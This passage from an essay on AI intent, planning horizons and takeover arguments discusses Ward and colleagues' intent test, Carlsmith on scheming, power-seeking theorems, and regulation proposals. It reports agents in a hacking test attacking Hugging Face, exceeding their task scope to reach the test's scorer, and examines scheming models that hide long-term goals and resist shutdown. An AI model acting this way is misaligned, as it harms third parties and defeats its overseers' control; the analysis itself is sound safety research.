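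The weather model is the most doubtful entry. It may forecast ten days ahead, but foresight here means predicting the results of one's own actions, and its forecasts don't change the weather. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always has zero MEG towards something it can't affect. But a forecast does affect its own error, and the goal of keeping that error small predicts the model's output well. If we count the error, which arrives ten days after the forecast, as an outcome, the weather model belongs in the same cell as the corridor table.

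## Intention and the difference between foreseeing and intending

An agent that plans its walk down the corridor foresees both reaching the prize and wearing the carpet. If it intends only to reach the prize, the difference between foreseeing and intending can't be how far ahead the agent looks or how sure it is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates several uses of the word "intention". People intend to do things in the future, such as finishing an essay by the end of the month. They act with an intention, as when someone types in order to finish the essay. They also do things intentionally, sometimes without a matching intention. Suppose a man is hired to pump water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. On the encyclopedia's account, he intentionally poisons the people inside, although he doesn't intend to harm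 them.

### Intentions as commitments

In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman describes people as "planning creatures" who often settle in advance what they will do. Bratman (1987) built on this idea a theory in which intentions are elements of plans that are usually partial. Someone who has decided to spend Friday in Paris stops considering whether to go, starts working out how to get there and turns down a lunch in London that day, but she doesn't have to choose a train yet. A strong desire to see Paris is not enough for an intention, because she could have the desire without having decided whether to go.

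An expected side effect has none of these roles. If she expects to come home tired, she doesn't look for ways to get tired, and she doesn't change her plans if she finds she can sleep on the train. Similarly, an agent that intends to get the prize would look for another route if it met a wall, but it wouldn't start stamping to wear down the carpet if the carpet proved tougher than expected.

### Direct and oblique intent

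Criminal courts need a similar distinction because the same death can be murder or manslaughter depending on what the killer intended. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on English and American law to define intent for programs that learn their own behaviour.

A person directly intends a result if it is the purpose of the act. The result need not be pleasant, since a dental patient may aim at a painful extraction. A person also intends the means necessary to achieve that purpose. When a defendant bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption, an English court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official.

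Oblique intent covers side effects that a person knows are practically inevitable. Ashton's example is someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The bomber knows the passengers' deaths are virtually certain if the bomb explodes, although killing them is not the purpose. In England and Wales, this kind of intent can be enough for murder. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted, makes a similar distinction between acting purposely and acting knowingly.

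Probability matters only for oblique intent. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still directly intends to kill. A person obliquely intends a side effect only when they believe that it is practically certain to follow if their plan succeeds. Both tests depend on what the accused foresaw, not on what a reasonable person would have foreseen.

A planner that walks down the corridor therefore directly intends to get the prize and obliquely intends to wear down the carpet. The agent that reads "right" from a table predicts neither result, so it has neither kind of intent. Ashton points out that model-free programs may master games without explicitly predicting the outcome of any action. The Sokoban network shows that some do make such predictions, so a court would have to examine the particular program.

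Ashton also lists seven requirements for a definition of intent that suits algorithms. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, summarise them roughly as follows:

1. The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result.
2. The result need not be likely.
3. Foreseeability and causation depend on the agent's own view of the world.
4. Intent does not depend on success.
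5. An agent that directly intends a result also directly intends the necessary steps towards it.
6. An agent can indirectly intend side effects, even ones it doesn't want.
7. An agent can intend a result of its future actions only if it is committed to taking them.

Ward and colleagues define direct intent and claim that their definition meets every requirement except the sixth, which they leave out on purpose.

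### A test for which results an agent intends

In the simplest form of the definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if an action it did not choose would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance money is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 4 and he doesn't care about the car. He then gains 6 by burning the garage and 0 by leaving it alone.

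| What we guarantee if Bob leaves the garage alone | Value of leaving it | Value of burning it | Did he intend this result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He gets the insurance money | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Alice's car burns | 0 | 6 | No |

If Bob were guaranteed the money, he would have no reason to start the fire. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. This would be true even if he disliked destroying the car, because leaving the garage alone would no longer save it. A court might still find that he obliquely intended the damage.

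The definition also counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If any of these things were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip that part of its plan, so it intends all of them. AI safety researchers call such means instrumental goals and consider some of them dangerous.

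A likely result can be unintended. For example, a robot surgeon may operate on a patient who will probably die in surgery but would certainly die without it. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death, because guaranteeing that the patient would die would not make withholding surgery more attractive to the surgeon.

The simple test can miss some of the reasons for an action when there are several. Suppose Alice gives to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and reduces her tax. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs 5, so giving is worth 7. Keeping her money would be worth only 4 if she still got one of the benefits, but 8 if she still got two. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good as the action. Here any two of the benefits form such a set, so Alice intends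 all three. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list. Removing that outcome from a set never makes a difference, so it belongs to no smallest set and she doesn't intend it.

The calculation uses the agent's beliefs. Ward and colleagues discuss a standard case from philosophy in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

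### The coin that delivers the prize

Researchers usually can't inspect an agent's beliefs and values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition. The experimenter changes the world so that the outcome will happen whatever the agent does, then checks whether the agent acts differently. If it does, the agent intended the outcome, subject to the same rule about smallest sets.

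The two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and chooses its usual action over the alternative only when that action is strictly better.

To test whether the corridor agent intends to get the prize, we make the coin deliver the prize as well, at the moment when the walk would have ended. With γ = 0.9, taking the coin is now worth 0.5 + 0.73 = 1.23, while walking is still worth 0.73. To test whether the agent intends to wear down the carpet, we instead make taking the coin cause the same wear as a walk. The coin is still worth 0.5, so walking remains better.

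| Agent | The coin also delivers the prize | The coin also wears down the carpet | What it intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner that hears about the change | Takes the coin | Walks | The prize |
| A fixed table | Walks | Walks | Neither |
| A table retrained after the change | Takes the coin | Walks | The prize, if we count the training |

The fixed table and the retrained table start with the same entries, so the difference between their verdicts comes from the training. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about a thermostat. If someone rewires a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat won't adapt. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. By the paper's definition, the thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it, just as the corridor table is an agent only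 together with its training. The paper concludes that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

It would be odd, though, to say that the training process intends the prize. Q-learning finds out by trial and error that the coin now brings a larger reward, and does not predict this before the first try. It passes the behavioural test but fails Ashton's requirement that the agent foresee the result. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their test depends on a match between the experimenter's causal model and the agent's own, and a process of trial and error may have no model to match. The people who retrain the table may foresee the prize and want the agent to get it, in which case they are the ones who intend it.

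CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin, provides a real case. Researchers trained one agent in levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put a coin in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and kept running to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course for the coin, so by their test it intended to get the coin. However, the varied training could also have taught this agent a simple rule to move towards coins, and only a test in situations its training didn't cover could rule this out.

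### Seeing further

An agent with a longer planning horizon foresees more effects of its actions, but it doesn't necessarily intend more of them. Ward and colleagues prove that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the agent's decision to something the agent values. Suppose the planner's model now extends to next year, so the planner predicts that someone will replace the carpet in spring, that the work will close the corridor for a week, and that a carpet shop will make a sale. If the planner values only the coin and the prize in its current run, it doesn't intend any of these events, because none of them leads to anything it values.

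Planning further ahead adds intentions when it reveals something that matters to the agent. A planner that simulates only one step and has no stored value estimates takes the coin and can't intend the prize. If it simulates the whole walk, it goes for the prize and also intends to reach the second cell on the way.

What the agent values matters as much as how far ahead it looks. If the planner also valued prizes in next year's runs, it would lose some of them because of the closed corridor. It might then tread lightly in order to save the carpet, which would make saving the carpet one of its intentions.

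Oblique intent is more sensitive to foresight, because it covers any side effect that the agent knows to be virtually certain. But agents are usually less certain about more distant events. If an agent is 99% sure of each step in a chain of events, and one wrong step spoils the forecast, it is only about 37% sure of the hundredth step. Most distant side effects will therefore be well short of virtually certain, though some, such as the gradual wear of a carpet under regular use, will not.

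A long behavioural horizon without foresight does not give a policy either kind of intent. The corridor table's first step leads toward a prize that comes three moves later than the coin. With a high enough γ in training, it would also lead toward a prize a thousand moves later, but the table would not foresee the result at either distance.

### One decision or a commitment over time

Bratman's central idea, commitment, is hard to capture in a definition that covers only a single decision. Ward and colleagues leave extending their definition to several decisions for later work. They still claim that it captures commitment, because the single decision can be the choice of a whole policy, which settles all the agent's later actions.

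That works only if the agent carries out the policy. Suppose we move the coin to the third cell and make it worth 0.6, and the agent discounts hyperbolically, so that a reward n steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + n). From the first cell, the coin counts for 0.6/3, or 0.2, and the prize for 1/4, or 0.25, so the agent plans to walk past the coin. When it reaches the third cell, the coin counts for 0.6 and the prize for only 0.5. If it decides afresh in every cell, it takes the coin, although it originally chose a policy of walking to the end. By the single-decision definition, it intended to get the prize when it set out, even though nothing kept it to that plan.

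For Bratman, intentions serve partly to keep an agent to a plan despite such temptations. The corridor table also involves no reconsideration, but it contains no unfinished plan and no reasoning about means, so its persistence is not commitment in this sense.

Bratman's theory has difficulties too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma about why people should stick to their plans. If settling on an action gives a person an extra reason to do it, a foolish decision can help justify itself. If it gives no reason, it is hard to see why sticking to the plan is rational when the person would choose differently on reconsidering. People also do many things intentionally without planning them, such as waving to a friend. Ward and colleagues define only the intention with which an agent acts, so the objection about commitment limits the scope of their definition without refuting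 it. An agent can satisfy the definition and still be unable to carry a project through.

### What behaviour leaves open

Another objection is that words such as "intends" don't belong in descriptions of AI systems. Ward and colleagues cite the researcher Murray Shanahan, who warns that terms such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" encourage people to treat the systems as human. They reply that a testable definition makes the word precise. This deals with vagueness, much as Dennett's view does by tying goals to prediction. But readers may still take "intends" to imply that a system cares about the outcome or deserves blame, which the test doesn't measure. A researcher can avoid this problem by reporting only the test result, for example that the agent walked to the prize but stopped doing so once the coin delivered the prize.

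Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In one demonstration, they told it to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long, yellow fruit. It no longer hinted when the user mentioned a banana without any hints, but it still hinted when the user mentioned an apple. By the test, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana", not "apple". These results come from single conversations, and Ward and colleagues note that small changes in a prompt can affect a model's answers and that it can be hard to judge whether an answer has meaningfully changed.

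Another demonstration gave an ambiguous result. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Because GPT-4's behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, a simple reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which predict the same two answers. GPT-4 may not have connected the text with explosives until the user named one, much as Louis didn't connect the pedestrian with his uncle. In that case, it did not intend to teach anyone to make an explosive. Or it may have understood the text from the start and, after the user's remark, given more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case, the teaching may have been intentional.

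Evidence from inside the model could help decide between them. Researchers could check whether the model's activations represented an explosive during the first translation, as others have read plans from the Sokoban network's activations. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that it could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent. Investigators can look inside an algorithm, but what they find may be as hard to interpret as the behaviour.

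### Inferring motives from written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is another kind of evidence. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

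They had AI systems label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the agent's task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
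| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of the agent's task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

According to the AI analysis, the main motive was to understand the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and to find solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. If that is right, access to Hugging Face's systems was an intended means, like the bribe to the mayor. Any disruption to the company may have been a side effect. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. They knew they were exceeding their instructions, but that doesn't mean exceeding them was their purpose.

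The table can't show which reasons were sufficient. Each agent had almost four reasons on average, and as with Alice's donation, removing one might not have changed what the agent did. The corresponding experiment would be to tell an agent how the scorer works before it decides whether to join. The investigators could not run this experiment on the main model involved because they had no way to query it.

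The investigators also had doubts about the labels. METR reports that they had no time to inspect the classifications carefully and that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

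Even accurate labels would describe only what the agents wrote, and models can leave out influences on their decisions, as they did with the hints in Anthropic's experiment. METR also found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them, and that they tended to join existing work without thinking much about whether it would benefit their own task. Habit could explain some of this. If an agent still joined after learning everything it wanted to know about the scorer, either it had another sufficient reason or it was joining whatever the other agents were doing.

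## Arguments from long horizons to dangerous AI

Many AI safety researchers fear something worse than an agent that joins an attack because other agents are doing it. They fear a system that works against the people who built it in order to reach a distant goal of its own. An argument that long horizons lead to such systems needs four steps:

1. Training on long tasks gives policies long horizons.
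2. Policies with long horizons plan.
3. Their plans serve goals that reach beyond the task.
4. Such goals give them reasons to gain power or resist correction.

Different writers defend different steps of the argument. Someone who thinks each of the four steps is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the probability that all four are true at about 41%.

### Long tasks without long training

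OpenAI Five played better when its designers lengthened the horizon of its objective, which supports the claim that training on long tasks gives policies long horizons. But a game of Dota 2 lasts only 45 minutes, and OpenAI could run huge numbers of them. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) considers a company that wants a model to maximise its profit over the next year. To train the model on year-long episodes, the company would have to let it act, wait a year, reward it and repeat the process many times, which would take too long.

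Carlsmith describes two other methods. Developers could build an agent out of language models whose training never depended directly on whether the agent achieved its users' long-term goals. Or they could train a model on short episodes and reward it when its behaviour seems likely to raise next year's profit, much as MONA's overseer rewards steps that seem likely to help later. With either method, a system might do a year's work although its training objective covered only minutes or hours.

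Developers have strong reasons to find a training method that works for long tasks. Carlsmith points out that even training a chatbot to be harmless has a long-term purpose, since its developers want it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. The rest of the argument therefore has to start from an AI's success at long tasks, however it was trained.

### Obstacles and wants

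Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that success at long tasks comes with having goals. A long task in the real world, such as a large engineering project, involves unexpected obstacles. A system that switched to a different target at every obstacle would not reliably reach its original one, so a system that succeeds must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this wanting something "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what the system is like inside. We might say that a blender wanted to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, though we wouldn't say this of an ordinary blender.

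In 2023, language models did badly at many long tasks and showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares considers these "more-or-less the same fact" and thinks it would be at least extremely surprising if models got better at long tasks without showing more signs of wanting things.

Soares's argument supports goal-directedness in Dennett's sense better than it supports planning. Suppose any of ten obstacles can appear at each of the corridor's four steps, and the agent sees an obstacle only when it reaches it. There are 10,000 possible combinations, but an agent with 40 stored responses, one for each obstacle at each step, can get past all of them and keep heading for the prize without predicting anything. Stored responses fail when an obstacle is new, or when the right first step depends on an obstacle three steps later. Soares has these cases in mind, and an agent that can predict the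 results of its actions has a clear advantage in them.

#### Whose target is it?

In the discussion under the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objects that a system may be good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. It might answer the same question about Y just as well. It would then have a general skill at working out consequences, and the person asking would supply the goal.

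A defender of Soares replied with Soares's earlier argument that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to get a complete plan in advance. A research project with ten stages and ten possible results at each would need a plan with ten billion branches. On this view, the reasoning system therefore has to keep running as results come in, and that running system is what people need to worry about.

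Other commenters answered that a user could ask again for the next action after every surprise. One imagined an AI working towards a six-month objective while a person rates each hour of its work. Such an AI might come to want good ratings, or something else, without wanting to achieve the objective.

Christiano also thinks the argument uses "want" in two senses. In the first, a model wants X if it adapts its strategy for getting X to obstacles, so a user can change what it wants by changing the prompt. In the second, which arguments about AI risk depend on, people can't control or test for what the model wants. Soares's defender preferred to leave control out of the definition. On this view, AI systems will come to want things, and whether people can see and choose those wants is a separate question.

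This exchange supports a weaker conclusion than Soares needs. He may be right that any system that completes long projects steers towards a target, but the target could be in the prompt rather than in the network. Soares expects a system to end up with a mix of goals that correlated with success in training, rather than the goals its developers trained it to have. Human desires for good meals and warm nights similarly once correlated with having descendants.

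The two sides never agreed on a test. Christiano asked for a task that AI systems won't be able to do until they want things. He rejected one of Soares's examples, a series of novels full of foreshadowing, because a writer can decide on the ending, note it down and then plant the hints. This takes planning but no lasting desire. A defender proposed training a model only on data up to 1990 and checking whether it could come up with certain later ideas about what superintelligent machines should aim for, but that would test original thought more than wanting.

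METR's time horizons have grown from minutes to many hours since then, so if Soares is right, AI systems should also show more wanting. The attack on Hugging Face only partly fits his view. Many agents treated the test's scorer as an obstacle to get around, but agents also often joined the attack without a clear aim.

### One goal or a new one each time

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* accepts that future AI systems will have goals in a modest sense, and expects them to stay on course for an outcome and get around obstacles. Similarly, if a rat has learned to walk three steps to a lever and we place the rat six steps away, we expect it to walk six steps. We can predict its behaviour better by assuming that it is heading for the lever.

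It argues that the standard stories of AI takeover need a further assumption, which it calls consequentialist planning. Under this assumption, the policy has preferences about what happens after its training episode ends, these preferences stay much the same from one episode to the next, and the policy chooses its actions because they best satisfy them. An assistant might make sure that one user gets to a meeting next Thursday, which may be well after the episode ends, and then investigate a scientific question for another user. Each job involves planning for an outcome, but the assistant doesn't need to pursue any common outcome across the two.

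The essay presents this as a difference between two claims:

- In every episode, there is some outcome that the policy pursues.
- There is some outcome that the policy pursues in every episode.

Success at many long tasks is evidence for the first claim, but the first claim doesn't imply the second, just as everyone's having a mother doesn't mean that one woman is everyone's mother. For a policy to hide its aims during training so that it can act on them later, something closer to the second claim must be true.

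### How a goal could outlast its training

Carlsmith's report is about scheming, in which a model behaves well in training as part of a strategy to gain power for itself or other AIs. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, which Carlsmith defines as the period over which training responds to an action's consequences. Carlsmith describes three ways such a goal might arise, which differ in whether the model already knows that it is a model in training. Researchers call this knowledge situational awareness.

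A model might acquire a long-term goal before it understands its situation. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in each episode. If the model doesn't know that other episodes exist, it might learn to want gold coins over all time, because this works as well as wanting them only in the current episode. Once it understands its situation, it could decide to cooperate until training is over.

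The goal could also arise later. A scientific model might understand that it is in training but not exploit this until its goals develop into a desire to understand as much of the universe as possible.

In both cases, the model develops a long-term goal for reasons other than the reward from scheming, and scheming follows. In the remaining case, training produces the goal because scheming earns reward. For example, a model that is curious only about the current episode might neglect its assigned work. If curiosity about the distant future would lead it to cooperate strategically, it would earn more reward, so training might extend its curiosity beyond the episode.

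Carlsmith has doubts about this last route, because training changes a network in tiny steps and each step has to improve the reward. Making a model's curiosity last slightly longer may not be enough to make it scheme. He compares this to adjusting the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family so that he cares about the distant future instead, which no tiny change seems likely to do. But Carlsmith doesn't rule the route out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable, as when people thought that eyes could not evolve.

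#### Do goals come with time limits?

The main reason to expect long-lasting goals is that a time limit may be an extra feature that a model has to learn. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may still have the goal of solving it after the five minutes are up. If a model does learn a limit, the limit may be in simulated steps or words rather than minutes, so it might correspond to any length of time in the real world.

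*Two Tales of AI Takeover* replies that many goals have limits built in. Baking bread and winning this chess match both specify when the job is done. The essay also criticises the argument that long-term goals are likely because so many of them would lead a model to behave well in training. A large number of possibilities matters only if there is already some reason to expect one of them. The essay cites Quintin Pope's parody of the argument, in which image generators secretly draw a llama before drawing what the user asked for, because there are so many possible llamas.

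Training also works against long-term goals that reduce the current reward. In Carlsmith's example, a model spends its five minutes writing to ask the world to solve the problem within the next century. The model earns no reward for this, so training makes the behaviour less likely. Developers can also deliberately look for such goals by offering the coin-collecting model fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode. If it accepts, they can train it not to.

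This test works best before the model has situational awareness. A model that knows it is in training may protect its long-term goal by turning down the offer. It would then be indistinguishable from a model that cares only about the current episode, because both would take the same step in the corridor.

#### Longer episodes and longer plans

Carlsmith thinks that longer episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long episodes gets used to thinking about distant consequences and learns to predict them better, so it already has some of what a schemer needs. But even month-long episodes put no direct pressure on a model to care about other galaxies in five trillion years, and training still penalises any model that gives up reward within the month for their sake, unless the model is scheming. Carlsmith calls part of his view a "very hazy" intuition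 and offers no experiment to support it.

Short episodes can be risky too if developers use them to teach a long-term goal. A supervisor may be able to tell that a model's plan will probably make a company successful in three years, but not whether the plan will also do a lot of harm. Training then can't favor a model that pursues success without the harm over one that pursues success regardless of harm.

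A policy might also plan further ahead than any of its training episodes. In an exchange with Richard Ngo in the comments on Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), Christiano describes several ways a model trained over 100 days might act sensibly over 10,000. It could gather money and influence, which are useful for almost anything later. It could also apply a short-term forecast repeatedly, or deduce what would be good over the longer period. Or, having learned to group hours into days and days into weeks, it could go on to months and years. Christiano adds that training over longer and longer periods would gradually remove ways of thinking that don't carry over to longer horizons.

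This is plausible, since a learner that calculates its answers instead of memorising them could handle a corridor of 1,000 cells after training on corridors of up to ten cells.

Ngo mainly doubted that a system that understands the world well enough to transfer its skills to tasks with slow feedback would favour easily measured goals there. People can quickly learn to pursue subtle aims in an unfamiliar field after a few instructions. Christiano replied that learning to act over longer periods doesn't guarantee learning to care about what is hard to measure, and he called such questions about generalisation "pretty wide open". Most of his routes would extend a model's planning whatever its goal was, but a policy that follows the one that begins with gathering money and influence is already seeking power.

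### Reasons to gain power

Soares expects a system that is good at overcoming obstacles to treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalize a related idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal to keep more options open. Some of their results require a discount factor γ close to 1.

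A small example shows why the discount factor, γ, matters. An agent can let someone switch it off permanently, or it can enter a hall, then choose one of three rooms and stay there forever. Each situation, including being off, has its own reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The best of three random rewards is 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 for a single one. The chance that avoiding shutdown is optimal is 0.5 + 0.25γ. If the agent must first pass through 100 places, each with its own random reward, the chance is 0.5 + 0.25γ¹⁰⁰.

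| γ | Rooms one step beyond the hall | Rooms reached after 100 places |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.999 | 75% | 72.6% |

An agent gains from extra options only if its horizon is long enough to reach them. With more rooms to choose from, the percentages for a long horizon would come close to 100.

However, developers don't choose rewards at random. If they give the highest reward for accepting the switch, the optimal policy accepts it. Turner and colleagues also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. If no switch appeared in training, a policy stored as a table has no entry for it, and what a neural network would do depends on how it generalises. The theorems show which behaviour earns the most reward, but whether a trained policy has a reason to behave that way depends on what it predicts and values.

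*Two Tales of AI Takeover* also argues that more power might help a system reach an outcome it prefers, but seeking power might still not be the best choice given everything it values. A sprinter, for example, may want to win the race and still refuse to poison the other runners. A later review of Soares's post similarly suggests that an AI could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and that the desire to act with integrity could win when the two conflict.

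Whether an AI would try to take over also depends on its chance of success. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* (2024), Carlsmith argues that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on assuming that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 to an AI, a successful takeover is worth 100 and a failed one is worth nothing. Attempting a takeover then makes sense only if the chance of success is above 10%.

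An AI can cause harm without having goals beyond its task. Carlsmith notes that a model whose only goal is reward within a month-long episode would have a reason to help seize control of the reward process if doing so increased its reward within that month. The leading motives METR found in the Hugging Face attack also concerned the test the agents were taking. Longer-lasting goals matter most for whether a system would behave well throughout training while waiting for a better opportunity to act on them.

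### Banning long-term planning agents

The review of Soares's post mentions that the danger could also be avoided by not building AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argues that the law should require this. Its co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The article argues that long-term planning agents (LTPAs) have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable ones. Its main proposal is that "developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs", and it also calls for strict controls on the resources needed to build them.

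"Long-term" refers to a horizon and "planning" to foresight. The incentive to escape control also requires a goal that human control could get in the way of. These can come apart:

| System | Long horizon | Foresight | Goal that human control could frustrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table for a corridor of 1,000 cells | Yes | No | No |
| Adviser that plans a year ahead but wants only immediate approval | Its plans have one | Yes | Only its approval |
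| Assistant that pursues a year-long goal set by its user | Yes | Yes | Possibly, while it has that goal |
| Collector that wants gold coins over all time | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Carlsmith gives the example of an AI adviser. A person asks an AI how to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, and rewards it only for the next steps it suggests. The person couldn't think of these steps but can recognise good ones. If the AI can't seize control of its reward, its best strategy may be to give advice that really works. Carlsmith considers this adviser much safer than an AI whose own goal is to make the billion dollars. The arrangement fails if the person can't tell good advice from bad. He also accepts that it may be fairly easy to turn such an adviser into a dangerous long-term agent, for example with a simple program that carries out whatever the adviser suggests.

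A ban on systems that produce long-term plans would cover the adviser. Limiting the ban to systems with long-term goals of their own would make the adviser legal, but regulators would then have to find out what goals a system has. Cohen and colleagues expect testing to fail at a very similar task.

#### Could a regulator recognise one?

It should be easier to test whether a system can plan over long periods than whether it would misuse that ability. Reading the training code isn't enough to tell whether a system can plan this way, because the Sokoban network learned to plan from model-free training, and a company can combine models trained on short episodes into an agent that works for weeks.

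A better test is to change a late requirement of a long project and check whether the system's early decisions change. If they change in a situation unlike any in its training, the system is probably planning. If they don't, it might still plan well with a better prompt or better tools, or it might be hiding its ability, so the test can show that a system falls under the ban but can't show that it doesn't.

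Researchers could also look for a plan inside the system, but a plan for a year of work would be much larger than a Sokoban route or a rhyme. A language model would probably have to write most of it down, so an inspector could read it, though the text might not include the plan's purpose.

These difficulties make the proposed controls on resources important, because a regulator can count chips before anyone builds the system. However, the number of chips is a weak indicator of whether a system can plan over long periods. A large model may lack that ability, and a small program added to an existing model may provide it.

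### Regulating autonomous operation instead

In *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, Osogami (2025) shares the concern about existential risk but proposes regulating agents instead by the extent to which they operate on their own, measured by their sequences of actions. A regulator could measure this largely from an agent's logs, without deciding whether the agent has foresight or goals. For example, a rule might require a person's approval after every 50 actions.

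Such a rule would sometimes apply to the wrong systems. An agent that sorts a thousand letters takes a long sequence of actions but needs no plan. Carlsmith's adviser takes one action at a time and waits for a person to respond, so its sequences would be very short even if its plan covered a year. The rule would then rely on the person approving each step, who may not understand where the steps are leading.

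The rule would still limit what a planner could do before someone had a chance to stop it, whatever its goals. To do this, the rule would have to apply to the combined actions of cooperating agents. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents built on one another's work, so the attack as a whole could run much longer than any one agent's part in it.
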